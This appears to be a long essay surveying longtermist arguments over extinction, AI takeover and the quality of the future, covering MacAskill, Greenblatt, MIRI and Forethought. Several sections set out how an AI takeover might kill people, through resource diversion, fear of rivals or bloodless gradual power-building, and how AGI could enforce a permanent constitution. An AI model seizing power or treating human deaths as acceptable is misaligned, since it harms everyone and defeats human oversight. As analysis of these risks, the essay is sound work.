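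Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, doubts that another species would take our place if we went extinct. Some traits, such as eyes and flight, have evolved independently in several lineages, which suggests that they would evolve again. Mogensen, citing Powell's book *Contingency and Convergence*, finds it reasonably plausible that human culture, in which each generation adds to the technology of the last, is not one of these traits. If he is right, a replacement species would be very unlikely, and an engineered pandemic might be the most important route to total extinction.

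Earth has produced one technological species in more than 500 million years of animal life. That would be unsurprising whether such species appear every billion years or so or humans were a fluke, so we can't tell from the record which is true.

The estimates depend heavily on whether intelligent life would evolve again. Ord's figure of 1 in 30 for an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics is a rough ceiling for extinction by that route, because it also includes permanent collapse. If intelligent life had a 90% chance of evolving again, the risk of losing the whole future this way would be at most 0.3%. With a 50% chance it would be at most 1.7%, and with no chance, 3.3%. So MacAskill's "<1%" requires either a high chance that intelligent life would evolve again or a lower pandemic risk than Ord's.

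Alien civilisations could reduce the loss further. Maxime Riché, another participant in the symposium, argued that they would eventually claim most of the resources that humanity's descendants left unused. MacAskill had already given this as a reason to work on the quality of the future. He thought it would make preventing total extinction at most ten times less valuable, and Riché agreed with that limit.

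### Would a takeover kill everyone?

MacAskill also claims that humans would survive most takeovers. When Niel Bowerman asked him to defend this, he replied on 26 May that current civilisation uses about one part in 10 trillion of the solar system's resources, and that the species could survive on a tiny fraction of what civilisation uses. An AI could take power without killing everybody, and humans would survive if even a few AI systems had a very slight wish to keep some people around, whether out of concern, nostalgia, scientific curiosity or a promise to human allies. He put the chance that humans survive past 2100, given a takeover, above 50%, and "maybe" at 80% or more.

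Greenblatt is somewhat more pessimistic. In what he describes as low-effort notes, he guesses that a takeover would have about a 25% chance of causing human extinction within 300 years. In expectation, about half of the people now alive, or roughly four billion, would die.

Greenblatt attributes most of the extinction risk to industrial growth. AI systems that built as fast as they could might boil the oceans or take the planet apart, and people would die as a by-product. Keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the systems could eventually reach. Greenblatt thinks it about 85% likely that the systems would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, because they cared a little or because someone else would give them something in return.

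He then allows a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough, because the systems might be racing one another, be too impatient to wait, or never act on the motive. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives about a 70% chance that people are safe from this danger. After further adjustments, he arrives at a 15% chance that industrial growth kills everyone. AI systems that actively want people dead add about four percentage points, and killing during the takeover adds about five.

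The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns against building superintelligence, thinks extinction is much more likely. In *The problem* (2025), it argues that most of the goals a superintelligence might have would be very bad for people. MIRI expects people to die for at least one of three reasons. An AI could divert the air, water and sunlight people need to other uses. It could also kill people because they might build a rival superintelligence. And self-copying machinery could give off enough heat and waste to make Earth uninhabitable within months. MIRI doesn't expect a superintelligence to spare people for the sake of trade either, just as people stopped "trading" with horses once they had cars.

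Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, rejects the argument that an AI would spare humanity because doing so would take so little of its resources. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), he imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. If it left a gap for Earth's sunlight, it would lose 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the energy it could collect. He compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, which Arnault would refuse. Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares make a similar point in *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI would need a reason to preserve humans, however easy that was, just as you would need a reason to keep 41 stones in your house.

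These examples show that no one is safe merely because sparing them would take few resources. MacAskill and Greenblatt agree, which is why both list reasons an AI might have to spare people. The disagreement is over whether a slight motive would be enough. In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, one reader noted that a billionth of the reachable resources might still be a galaxy. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05 spends the whole budget on peaches rather than putting 1% of it toward apples. Similarly, an AI that cared slightly about people might always find a use for the galaxy that it valued more.

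Greenblatt answered that he meant a different kind of caring, in which an agent gives up a small share of its resources however rich it becomes. He noted that most people wouldn't kill an alien species to gain one more galaxy. He later became less optimistic, putting only a 35% chance on AI systems caring enough about people for their own sake. He also raised the chance that industrial growth kills most people from about 25% to about 35%. His remaining optimism depends heavily on other parties trading with the AI to spare us, such as aliens or civilisations it could never contact, and nobody has any evidence about what such parties would want.

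The fact that sparing people would take few resources also matters less while an AI is still fighting for control. One commenter argued that an AI only a little smarter than humanity would have to fear missiles, sabotage and rival AI systems, and that a killer virus would make the rest of its plan much simpler. Greenblatt replied that coups are often surprisingly bloodless and that an AI could build up power gradually without provoking anyone. But human coup leaders usually need a population to rule, whereas an AI with enough robots would not. This makes deaths during a takeover harder to rule out than deaths from neglect afterwards.

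Another forum user, Linch, expects a takeover to kill either fewer than 5% of people or more than 95%. Greenblatt's average of 50% is compatible with that, since it could combine takeovers that kill very few people with takeovers that kill nearly everyone.

Even if MIRI is right and everyone dies, AI systems would still reach the stars, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect. In *Losing the Future*, also from the supplement, they picture a region ten thousand light years in radius where machines have enclosed every star to harvest its energy. The dispute over fatalities matters enormously to people alive now, but it therefore has much less bearing on whether a takeover would end the long-term future. Greenblatt doubts that moderate disagreements about the death toll should change what people work on.

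### Would the AI systems matter morally?

Yudkowsky and Soares fear that nobody would be happy in a future after an AI takeover, and that there might not be anything conscious in it. Some people in AI are less worried about AI succeeding humans. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares quote Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who asked whether it would be "so bad" if humans were not the final form of intelligent life.

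At the symposium, Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a global pause on AI development, rejected MacAskill's way of counting. He thought AI successors would probably be neither alive nor morally important, so a takeover that killed everyone should count as extinction in the full sense. He put the chance of this at about 90% this century unless governments enforce a moratorium on superintelligence. David Manheim was also surprised that anyone would expect conscious successors. He argued that systems without consciousness might be simpler and more useful to build, and that great intelligence doesn't obviously require consciousness.

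MacAskill was at least 80% confident that there would be many conscious AI systems after a takeover. He gave no argument for the figure, but Moorhouse offered a partial one. Octopuses seem to be conscious, yet their last common ancestor with vertebrates was a simple worm. Either consciousness evolved more than once or a very basic nervous system was enough for it, and either would suggest that it isn't hard to produce. Colbourn conceded some of this. However, the example is only weak evidence about software, because it concerns animals with neurons and bodies.

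If only conscious beings matter and the AI successors are not conscious, a takeover that killed everyone would be as great a loss as total extinction, even if the machines spread across the galaxies. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a conscious superintelligence would be unlikely to fill the universe with flourishing minds, so someone could accept MacAskill's 80% and still expect nearly all of the future's value to be lost.

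MacAskill can accept this too. *Beyond Existential Risk*, which he wrote with Guive Assadi, counts even its giant-panda takeover scenario as an existential catastrophe. He and Colbourn can therefore agree that preventing a takeover is extremely important. But MacAskill's reason is what the AI systems would do with the future, which is also the longtermist's main reason to fear a permanent dictator.

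### The cost of putting survival first

Some longtermists would resist this conclusion because they think the effects of nearly all events eventually fade. On the strictest version of their view, only extinction has lasting effects, and even those of a global dictatorship fade in the end. MacAskill and Assadi call this view persistence scepticism. They argue that it supports a narrower rule than the traditional focus on existential risk. The rule, which they call Max-PS, is to maximise the probability that human-originating civilisation survives.

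A civilisation of AI systems would be human-originating, because humans built the first of them. An AI takeover would therefore not end human-originating civilisation, even if every human died. MacAskill and Assadi conclude that Max-PS "will not lead to work on AI alignment", although alignment addresses the risk that Ord rated highest. People who followed Max-PS would work on engineered pandemics and perhaps war. They could still want to prevent a takeover because it might kill eight billion people, but that reason does not concern the far future.

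Colbourn could reply that machines without consciousness would not count as a civilisation, which would keep alignment within the rule. Anyone who expects AI successors to be conscious needs a different reason to work on alignment. The obvious one is that a future under AI control would be worse than one under human control and would stay worse. But that reason is incompatible with persistence scepticism, because it implies that a change in who holds power can last even when civilisation survives.

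## How much value could be lost even if humanity survives?

A change in who holds power matters to the far future only if it lasts and makes the future much better or worse. Even if such changes can last, which is a separate question, a longtermist who puts extinction first may consider them minor compared with losing the whole future. Researchers at Forethought instead expect that even if humanity survives, it will miss most of the value it could achieve, which would make the quality of the future a bigger problem than survival.

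### Survival times flourishing

MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, treats the expected value of the future as the product of two numbers:

expected value = *S* × *F*

*S*, for surviving, is the probability that the world avoids entering a future of almost no value this century. *F*, for flourishing, is the expected value of the future if it succeeds. Value is measured on a scale where extinction is worth 0 and a "best feasible future", at the 99.99th percentile of how well things might go, is worth 1.

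The formula leaves out futures in which the world fails to survive, because they are worth close to nothing by definition. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a supplement that MacAskill wrote with Philip Trammell, sets that threshold at a thousandth of the value of the best feasible future. The giant-panda takeover would therefore count against *S* even though people live through it, while a dictator who left the future worth 5% of the best feasible one would count against *F*.

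In his main example, MacAskill sets *S* at 0.8 and *F* at 0.1, which he says is close to his own view. The expected value is then 0.08. Removing every threat to survival would raise it to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Making the future perfect without reducing those threats would raise it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as large. Raising *F* from 0.1 to 0.125 would do as much good as removing every threat to survival.

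The ratio changes a great deal with the inputs:

| *S* | *F* | Gain if *S* rises to 1 | Gain if *F* rises to 1 | Flourishing gain ÷ survival gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

Flourishing offers a larger gain than survival whenever *F*, the share of possible value that survivors would achieve, is lower than *S*, the chance of survival. Someone who thinks survivors would achieve 90% of what is possible should see survival as the bigger problem, unless the risk to survival is under 10%. Forethought gives a range of 1.9 to 9,801 for the ratio of the gain from flourishing to the gain from survival, and settles on something like 100.

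The table's last row comes from a forum comment in which MacAskill imagined a pessimist who expects a 90% chance of AI takeover and thinks other problems will remove half the value of whatever future remains. The expected value is then 5%. Eliminating the risk of takeover would raise it to 50%, while halving both problems would raise it to 41%. He thought halving both was probably easier than eliminating one, so even this pessimist has some reason to work on flourishing.

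In MacAskill's example, total extinction is only a small part of the threat to survival. If the chance of extinction this century is 1% and *F* is 0.1, eliminating that risk adds 0.001 to the expected value. Raising *F* from 0.1 to 0.10125 would add the same amount.

A low *F* does not make survival less valuable in absolute terms. Suppose philosophers discovered that the best feasible future was ten times better than anyone had thought. *F* would fall to a tenth of its former level, but preventing extinction would preserve exactly as much value as before. Only the potential gain from improving the future would increase. The model is therefore compatible with Bostrom's enormous figures for the lives at stake in extinction.

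Forethought also argues that a world that needs saving from catastrophe is probably a bad one. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. In a well-run world the risk of catastrophe is 2% and *F* is 19%, while in a badly run world the risk is 38% and *F* is 1%. On average the risk is 20% and *F* is 10%, much as before. But if someone's work averted a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that the world is badly run, and the expected value of *F* is only 1.9%. Preventing catastrophe would then do about a fifth as much good as the simple formula implies.

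The opposite correlation is also possible. If AI needs very little computing power, a takeover is more likely, but a given amount of computing power could also support more good lives if people prevent one. Forethought considers its own argument stronger but admits that this is debatable. Nobody has measured either correlation.

### Why expect the future to fall short?

The case for flourishing depends on *F* being low, but many people would expect it to be high. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people, on Earth or beyond it, are all wonderfully happy and can do almost anything that doesn't harm others. They bargain instead of going to war, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds suffer very little. It is hard to believe that this society has missed most of what matters.

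*No Easy Eutopia*, an essay by Moorhouse and MacAskill in the *Better Futures* series, argues that even a common-sense utopia may lose most of the value the future could have had. The essay defines value using gambles. A future is worth 0.4, for example, if it is exactly as good as a 40% chance of the best feasible future and a 60% chance of extinction. Valuing common-sense utopia below 0.5 therefore means judging it worse than a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this is not intuitive. They reach this conclusion because they think a single moral mistake could remove most of the value from an otherwise splendid future.

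People have made such mistakes throughout history. Most societies since the invention of farming have practised some mix of slavery, the subjugation of women and brutal punishment, often without seeing anything wrong. Farms today cause intense suffering to tens of billions of animals a year, which Moorhouse and MacAskill think may cancel out most or all of the gains in human wellbeing. A rich and free society could go wrong just as badly. It might treat digital minds as property, or it might give them the vote and lose something distinctively human once they outnumber us. It might fill the galaxy with blissful machines when friendship and knowledge matter too, or with full human lives when only pleasure matters. Thoughtful people disagree about which of these would be mistakes, so any choice would be wrong on some reasonable moral view.

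Moorhouse and MacAskill model the value of the future as a product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, to show how one flaw could do so much damage. If six factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, their average is 0.78, but their product is 0.021. If five independent factors are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average future scores about 0.03, and a future at the 99.9th percentile scores 0.48.

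The model's conclusion depends almost entirely on multiplying the five factors. If the value of the future were their average instead, the average future would score 0.5. Moorhouse and MacAskill defend multiplication by comparing futures to lives. A life with good health, friends and work but severe depression may be closer to a middling life than to the best ones. Multiplying seems right for happiness but less so for diversity, since a free and happy civilisation whose members were rather alike would not obviously have lost most of its worth.

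Scale also lowers their estimate. On what they call a linear view, doubling the resources put to equally good use doubles the value, without limit. The part of the universe that people could affect contains some 20 billion galaxies, so even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of the best feasible future. Common-sense utopia would do worse, because it stays within the solar system. An illustrative table in the essay lists its value as 0.0001 on a view of this kind. That is below the supplement's threshold of one-thousandth, so a world that settled permanently into common-sense utopia would count as having failed to survive. Few people would use "survive" that way, and the lowest estimates of *F* depend heavily on the assumption that value keeps growing with resources.

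Even if only a small range of futures comes close to the best, people might still reach one. As Moorhouse and MacAskill point out, very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, but people routinely build aeroplanes because they are trying to. A low *F* therefore also requires that future people won't aim for what is best, or will try and fail.

### When safety makes the future worse

Suppose *F* really is low. Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of making an OK outcome as likely as possible, could still be a good guide if the actions that best prevent existential catastrophe were also the best overall. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives a formula that separates the two effects. An action's impact is

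(*P*ₓ − *P*_b)*K*_b + *P*ₓ(*K*ₓ − *K*_b)

Here *x* is the action and *b* is a baseline in which someone wastes the same time or money. *P*ₓ and *P*_b are the probabilities of avoiding existential catastrophe with the action and at the baseline. *K*ₓ and *K*_b are the expected values of the future in each case if no existential catastrophe occurs. The expression left of the plus sign is the action's "existential impact", the part of its value that comes from changing the odds of catastrophe. The expression on the right is its "trajectory impact", the part that comes from making a surviving civilisation's future better or worse. If the future has no value after an existential catastrophe, the two add up to *P*ₓ*K*ₓ − *P*_b*K*_b, which is the change in *S* × *F* in different notation.

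MacAskill and Assadi apply the idea to a hypothetical case they call Strong World Government, in which small terrorist groups have gained biological weapons that could kill everyone and the world's governments are deciding whether to unite. Uniting would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, which would make civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times.

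Suppose the future is worth 1 if humanity survives without the world government (*K*_b) and 0.95 if it survives with it (*K*ₓ). The probability of survival is 0.99 without the world government (*P*_b) and 1 with it (*P*ₓ). The existential impact is (1 − 0.99) × 1, a gain of 0.01, and the trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95 − 1), a loss of 0.05. Overall, the world government reduces the future's expected value by 0.04, about 4% of its original value. It is still the better choice under Maxipok, because it removes the risk of extinction and a 5% loss is too small to be an existential catastrophe.

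The answer depends on the numbers. If the terrorists had a 10% chance of killing everyone, the government would raise expected value from 0.90 to 0.95 and would be well worth having. At a 1% risk, it is worth having only if it reduces the future's value by less than 1%. Nobody could estimate the lasting harm of a world government to within a few percentage points, so we can't use the example to decide whether a real one would be worth having. But it does show that someone who looks only at existential risk could make the future worse, and that increasing control over people is a likely way to do so.

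### Are likely futures either nearly worthless or nearly ideal?

Followers of Maxipok would rarely face such a choice if surviving civilisations all ended up about equally good. Maxipok relies on an assumption that MacAskill and Assadi call Dichotomy, which holds that nearly all likely futures belong to one of two tight clusters, one with little or no value and the other with some very high value, and that no action can put the future anywhere else. If people can also change the odds of catastrophe, and differences within a cluster are tiny compared with the gap between the two, then the best actions have nearly all their impact by making catastrophe less likely.

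Bostrom suggested something similar in 2013, in reply to Beckstead's *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* (2013), which raised the same objection to Bostrom's argument as Beckstead's dissertation. Bostrom said that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely scenarios "fall relatively sharply into two distinct categories", very good and very bad. He accepted that it would be less useful if many scenarios were about equally plausible and varied smoothly in quality. This defence was conditional and milder than Dichotomy as MacAskill and Assadi state it.

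A permanent dictator seems to be an obvious counterexample to Dichotomy. The dictator could want what is best, what is worst or anything in between, and the value of the future would vary accordingly. For Dichotomy to hold, something would have to rule out most of that range. MacAskill and Assadi consider three things that might.

### Would societies converge on what is best?

Perhaps any civilisation that starts out good enough keeps improving. In the same reply, Bostrom raised the possibility that "many sufficiently good future civilizations would over time asymptote to the optimal track". *Beyond Existential Risk* compares this to gravity, where a planet eventually either captures a passing object or lets it escape. Similarly, a civilisation that could achieve 1% of the best possible value might be certain to go on to achieve 90%.

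MacAskill and Assadi argue that a dictator might discover what is morally best and not care. A dictator could also refuse to learn the truth about morality if learning it would change goals they liked. Democracies might fail to pursue what is best too, because of ignorance, self-interest or commitments that earlier generations had made. Evolutionary pressure might push all societies towards one form, but people who knew far more than we do could probably foresee this and coordinate to prevent it.

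Economics supplies a more ingenious argument for convergence, based on what people do when they become extremely rich. Suppose someone's utility is

*U* = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*y*)

where *x* is spending on themselves and *y* is spending on moral goods. The function *f* flattens out, because a tenth mansion adds less than the first. The function *g* is roughly a straight line, because saving the thousandth life does as much good as saving the first. Economists call such preferences quasilinear. For instance, let *f*(*x*) be the natural logarithm of *x* and *g*(*y*) be *y* divided by a million. An extra dollar spent on luxuries then adds 1/*x*, which is more than a dollar spent on morality adds until *x* reaches a million. Someone with $1 million to spend would give nothing to moral causes. Someone with the same preferences and $1 trillion would keep $1 million and spend the other 99.9999% on doing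 good.

If future people control whole galaxies, even a faint wish to do good could determine how they use nearly all of those resources. The exceptions would be people with no such wish, and there may be few of them.

The mathematics shows only that the surplus goes to whatever a person values linearly. MacAskill and Assadi point out that this could be something selfish, such as living as long as possible or collecting star systems. It could also be status: one person who wants to be the richest can stop once they are, but a thousand people who each want to be the richest will compete without limit. Or it could be a mistaken moral ideal. A believer following *g* perfectly might fill a galaxy with temples to a favourite god.

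One reader of the paper suggested a way to repair the argument. People who want to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be, have a reason to share evidence and arguments, and might come to hold similar moral views. If so, they would produce similar futures, as Dichotomy requires, even if they were all wrong. But this applies only to people with that motive. The temple builder, for example, might still want temples after considering all the shared evidence. Even people who have the motive may start from assumptions too different for discussion to bring them to similar views.

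Another version of the argument, from a forum reply to Beckstead in 2013, relied on AI. Someone might build a superintelligence and instruct it to work out what people would want after ideal reflection. It could then correct its makers' moral errors, so making them slightly nicer would achieve very little. On this view, anything short of this would go badly wrong, so the whole future would depend on whether humanity succeeded. This is probably the best reason to think that solving alignment would also lead to flourishing. But those in control would have to choose to give the AI that instruction, and a small group that had just taken over the world could tell it to obey them instead.

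### Does value have an upper limit?

Dichotomy could also hold because near-perfect futures are easy to reach. If value has a ceiling and common-sense utopia is close to it, a larger and stranger civilisation could add little. Most people's judgements about gambles fit this view. MacAskill and Assadi admit that, intuitively, no future seems good enough to make a 0.1% chance of it and a 99.9% chance of extinction better than a guarantee of common-sense utopia. A ceiling also stops tiny chances of enormous rewards from dominating every decision.

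Their bounded version of utilitarianism adds up everyone's wellbeing, but as that total grows, the value assigned to it rises ever more slowly towards a limit. To support Dichotomy, the limit has to be low enough that most surviving civilisations get near it. It also has to be high enough that the world is not near it already, because otherwise the far future could add little value.

If value has a ceiling and the total includes everyone who has ever lived, the best thing to do today depends on how happy ancient societies and distant aliens were, which seems absurd. And if there are a vast number of aliens, humanity can change the total only slightly. Any smooth curve is nearly straight over a small enough stretch, so someone who accepted the ceiling would still act much as if value were linear.

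One can avoid this by limiting only the value of the difference humanity makes and leaving the aliens out, but then suffering becomes a problem. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a "common-sense infernotopia", in which all the resources of the solar system support long lives of excruciating pain. Someone can take a gamble that replaces it with either a hell ten times as large or a painless end to civilisation. If the larger hell is ten times as bad, the gamble is worth taking only when the chance of that hell is below 10%. MacAskill and Assadi find this plausible, and they think a hell could always be twice as bad if it were large enough. There would then be a limit to how good the future could be, but not to how bad. Its value could fall anywhere along a long negative range, with no reason to expect clusters.

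This combination can even count against survival. There are about 10²² star systems within reach. Suppose common-sense utopia around one star is nearly as good as things can get, while hells around all of them would be 10²² times as bad as a hell around one. Then a chance of that worst case much above 1 in 10²² would make humanity's survival bad in expectation. Someone who held this view might want to hasten extinction, which is not what a defender of Maxipok wants.

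Moorhouse and MacAskill also raise the problem of how to combine good and bad. If a theory applies separate bounded functions to good and bad things, one star system of misery counts for as much as one star system of joy, however many happy systems there are. On such a theory, a civilisation that used 1 part in 10²² of its resources for harm would lose about half of the achievable value. If the theory instead subtracts bad from good before applying a bound, a tiny change can greatly alter the result. For example, if a million galaxies of misery were exactly balanced by enough galaxies of joy, adding a single common-sense utopia around one star would turn a future no better than extinction into a nearly ideal one.

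These are serious objections to the formal theories but weaker ones to the intuition behind them, since linear views have implications at least as hard to believe. On a linear view, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is far better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia.

### Are the best uses of resources far better than the rest?

Suppose one way of using matter and energy produces thousands of times more value than nearly all the others. A civilisation that used its resources that way would have an enormously good future, and one that used them in any other way would have almost nothing by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi call the hypothetical best product "valorium" and the claim that such a level of value is possible "extremity of the best". More precisely, the claim is that positive uses of resources that fall clearly short of the best average less than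 a thousandth of the value of those close to the best.

The fact that almost every possible arrangement of matter is worthless doesn't show that almost every likely one is. For example, General Motors produces working cars even though almost no possible arrangements of matter are working cars.

The evidence from human experience is mixed. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey, over half of respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But sensations such as brightness and loudness grow with the logarithm of the stimulus, and some evidence suggests that pleasant feelings do too, in which case each further step up in pleasure would take a much larger increase in whatever causes it.

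MacAskill and Assadi also offer a choice between ten years that are all as good as the best moments of your life, and three days of the best experience possible followed by a little under ten years that are neutral overall. Three days is roughly a thousandth of ten years, so anyone who prefers the ten good years apparently doesn't think the best possible experience is a thousand times better than the best they have known. But people may be unable to imagine how good it would be. There was no evolutionary pressure to make human joy as intense as possible. A person can die in minutes, and nothing good that happens in minutes helps their genes nearly as much as dying harms them, which may be why extreme pain is easier to produce than extreme joy.

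MacAskill and Assadi recommend agnosticism about whether the best uses of resources are far better than most others. Five months earlier, in *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill had thought this likely, and said that mere uncertainty about it was nearly enough for their argument. The two positions are compatible, since *F* can be 10% without any thousandfold gap, but they are in tension. The further the best futures exceed ordinary good ones, the lower *F* is, and the closer the picture comes to Dichotomy.

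*The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better*, by Bentham's Bulldog (2026), a blogger who now works for Forethought, uses a simple model to compare extinction with a lower chance of a near-best future. The model assumes a 10% chance of extinction and, if humanity survives, a 10% chance of a near-best future. All other surviving futures are worth 1% as much as the near-best ones. According to the post, the 10% risk of extinction loses as much expected value as a 1.9% drop in the odds of a near-best future. On these numbers, a drop of about 1.2 percentage points is enough, which slightly strengthens the argument.

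In this model the future has a 9% chance of being near-best and a 91% chance of being worth 1% or less. That is very close to Dichotomy, but most of the bad cluster consists of worlds where people survive. Whether those worlds count as existential catastrophes depends on the definition. Under the supplement's one-thousandth threshold they do not, and improving them counts as work on flourishing. Under Bostrom's definition, a permanent loss of 99% of humanity's potential is surely drastic enough to count, and preventing it would be a priority under Maxipok. So even if the extremity of the best made Maxipok defensible, it would not make preventing extinction the top priority.

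### Divided resources and uncertainty

MacAskill and Assadi have two further objections to Dichotomy, which apply however good the best uses of resources are. First, different groups may control different parts of space. If those who pursue what is truly best hold 30% of the stars and everyone else produces almost nothing of value, the future achieves about 30% of what it could, and the share could just as well be any other size. Second, one person could divide their own resources in the same way. Slightly increasing the share that people with better values hold when space is settled would slightly improve the whole future without preventing any catastrophe.

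One reader replied that this depends on the number of groups. With two or three, the total value could vary widely. With millions, good and bad choices would average out, and nearly all surviving futures would have about the same value. Surviving until the division would then matter most, much as Maxipok implies. That is a fair point if the groups' values are independent. But if those values all come from the same few companies, governments or AI systems, the groups' mistakes will be similar and won't cancel out.

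The objection from uncertainty is that nobody knows whether societies converge, whether value has a ceiling or how much better the best uses of resources are. Someone who gives some weight to the view that possible futures fall into two clusters of value, and some to the view that they are spread smoothly, will therefore give plenty of probability to futures of middling value.

However, the case where Dichotomy is true could dominate the average, even if it is unlikely, if far more is at stake in it. MacAskill and Assadi find no good reason to expect this if Dichotomy rests on convergence or on a ceiling. If it rests on the extremity of the best, the answer depends on how one compares amounts of value between moral theories. One method is to assume that all theories agree about the size of some ordinary difference, such as how much worse the world is if you stub your toe. The theory with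 the thousandfold gap then has far more at stake than the others, so it gets most of the weight.

They reply that the same method would give even more weight to a theory with a hundred-thousandfold gap, and more still to one with a ten-billionfold gap, unless our confidence in the theories fell as fast as the gaps grew. The expected value of the best future would have no finite limit, which suggests that something is wrong with the method. They don't claim to know which method is right.

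### The case for putting survival first

Common-sense utopia remains the most natural reason to doubt that *F* is low. Moorhouse and MacAskill show how much its value depends on the treatment of moral uncertainty. Suppose someone divides their confidence equally among three views: an unbounded view that gives common-sense utopia a value of 0.0001, and two bounded views that each give it 0.8. If all three agree on how much better the best feasible future is than extinction, the average is 0.53. If survival normally led to a future like that, *F* would be over a half.

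Moorhouse and MacAskill reject this way of averaging because it makes the importance of a moral theory depend on astronomy. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe people could affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under this method, the unbounded view should then have lost nearly all its influence on decisions of a familiar size, which seems absurd. But the alternative methods give conflicting results. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a cautious option, with a 90% chance of common-sense utopia and 5% chances each of eutopia and extinction, with a bold option that has a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. The simple average strongly favours the cautious option. A method that equalises the spread of each theory's values favours it very slightly, and a method that compares the theories in pairs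 strongly favours the bold one. A low *F* therefore results partly from choices in moral theory that nobody knows how to settle.

Another weakness is that *S* × *F* measures how much value is missing, not how much anyone can recover, since nobody can choose to raise *F* to 1. MacAskill regards the difficulty of making progress as the strongest argument against his view, and claims only that flourishing is comparable in priority to survival.

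Readers have also defended Maxipok as a rule of thumb, which is how Bostrom presented it. Strong World Government shows that the rule can fail, but every rule of thumb sometimes does. One reader objected that MacAskill and Assadi had not shown that people would do better by following a different one. The same reader suggested a looser form of Dichotomy, in which most things that could permanently move civilisation away from the best outcomes might leave it with under a tenth of its potential value, and so would be existential catastrophes anyway. There would be exceptions, such as an even division of space between good and bad groups, but the rule would usually give the right answer. Like the thousandfold gap, this argument supports a broad concern with existential risk but gives no reason to single out extinction.

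A better reason to single out extinction is political. China, Russia and the United States might all agree not to do things that would kill everyone, since none of them would have to give up its idea of a good society. They would find it far harder to agree on which values or institutions should shape the future, and anyone who tried to settle that question for them might first have to seize a great deal of power.

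## Can anything short of extinction shape the future for millions of years?

An agreement about values or institutions would matter to the far future only if it lasted, and people who tried to make such things permanent have nearly always failed. The Egyptian pharaoh Akhenaten stopped the worship of every god except Aten, and gave some of his monuments names meaning that they would stand forever. After he died, the old religion gradually returned, and Egyptians demolished many of the monuments. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, who give this example in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), suggest that he might have succeeded if he could have enforced stability.

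Failures like his are the strongest reason to keep extinction as the top priority. Hutchinson has a strong intuition that the effects of our actions wash out, often within years and especially over centuries and millennia, whereas an extinct species stays extinct. Mogensen made a similar case at Tremlett's symposium in March 2025, writing that extinction is forever but efforts to improve values and institutions are "far more vulnerable to wash-out". He allowed one key exception, a lock-in event, and asked MacAskill whether the case for working on better futures depended on expecting one soon.

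MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) argues that events short of extinction could also shape the far future. The effects it describes might easily not have happened, last for a meaningful share of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably make the far future better or worse. MacAskill doesn't think the constant upheaval of the past rules out such effects. History could still settle into a lasting state, much as a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always ends up in one slot.

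### How AI could preserve a constitution

Finnveden and his co-authors argue that AGI would make it technically possible to build an institution that pursues almost any goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. MacAskill imagines a country, company or alliance that has no military rival and wants to make a constitution permanent. It trains an AGI to understand and enforce the constitution, and builds every military and police robot to obey that AGI. It stores copies of the AGI in many places so that no local disaster can destroy them all. To check whether the working systems have changed, it restarts an original copy and consults it. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

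Digital storage removes faulty copying, an old source of change. Suppose each copy of a piece of data has a 1% chance of corruption before the next check. If the institution keeps three copies and trusts the majority, the majority is corrupted about 3 times in 10,000. With five copies, this happens about once in 100,000. The error rate falls exponentially as the number of copies grows, provided the copies fail independently, which is more likely if they are kept far apart.

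An AI that acts in the world has to learn, and learning might change its goals, even if it started as a perfect copy. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several safeguards. The institution could often reset its systems to a state it has already tested, and have less experienced copies supervise any that need long memories. For a difficult decision, it could start several fresh copies of the original, brief each one differently and have them debate it. If some idea reliably changed the copies' views, a very cautious institution could keep every system away from that idea, or halt philosophy and technological progress altogether, which would make for a grim but probably stable civilisation.

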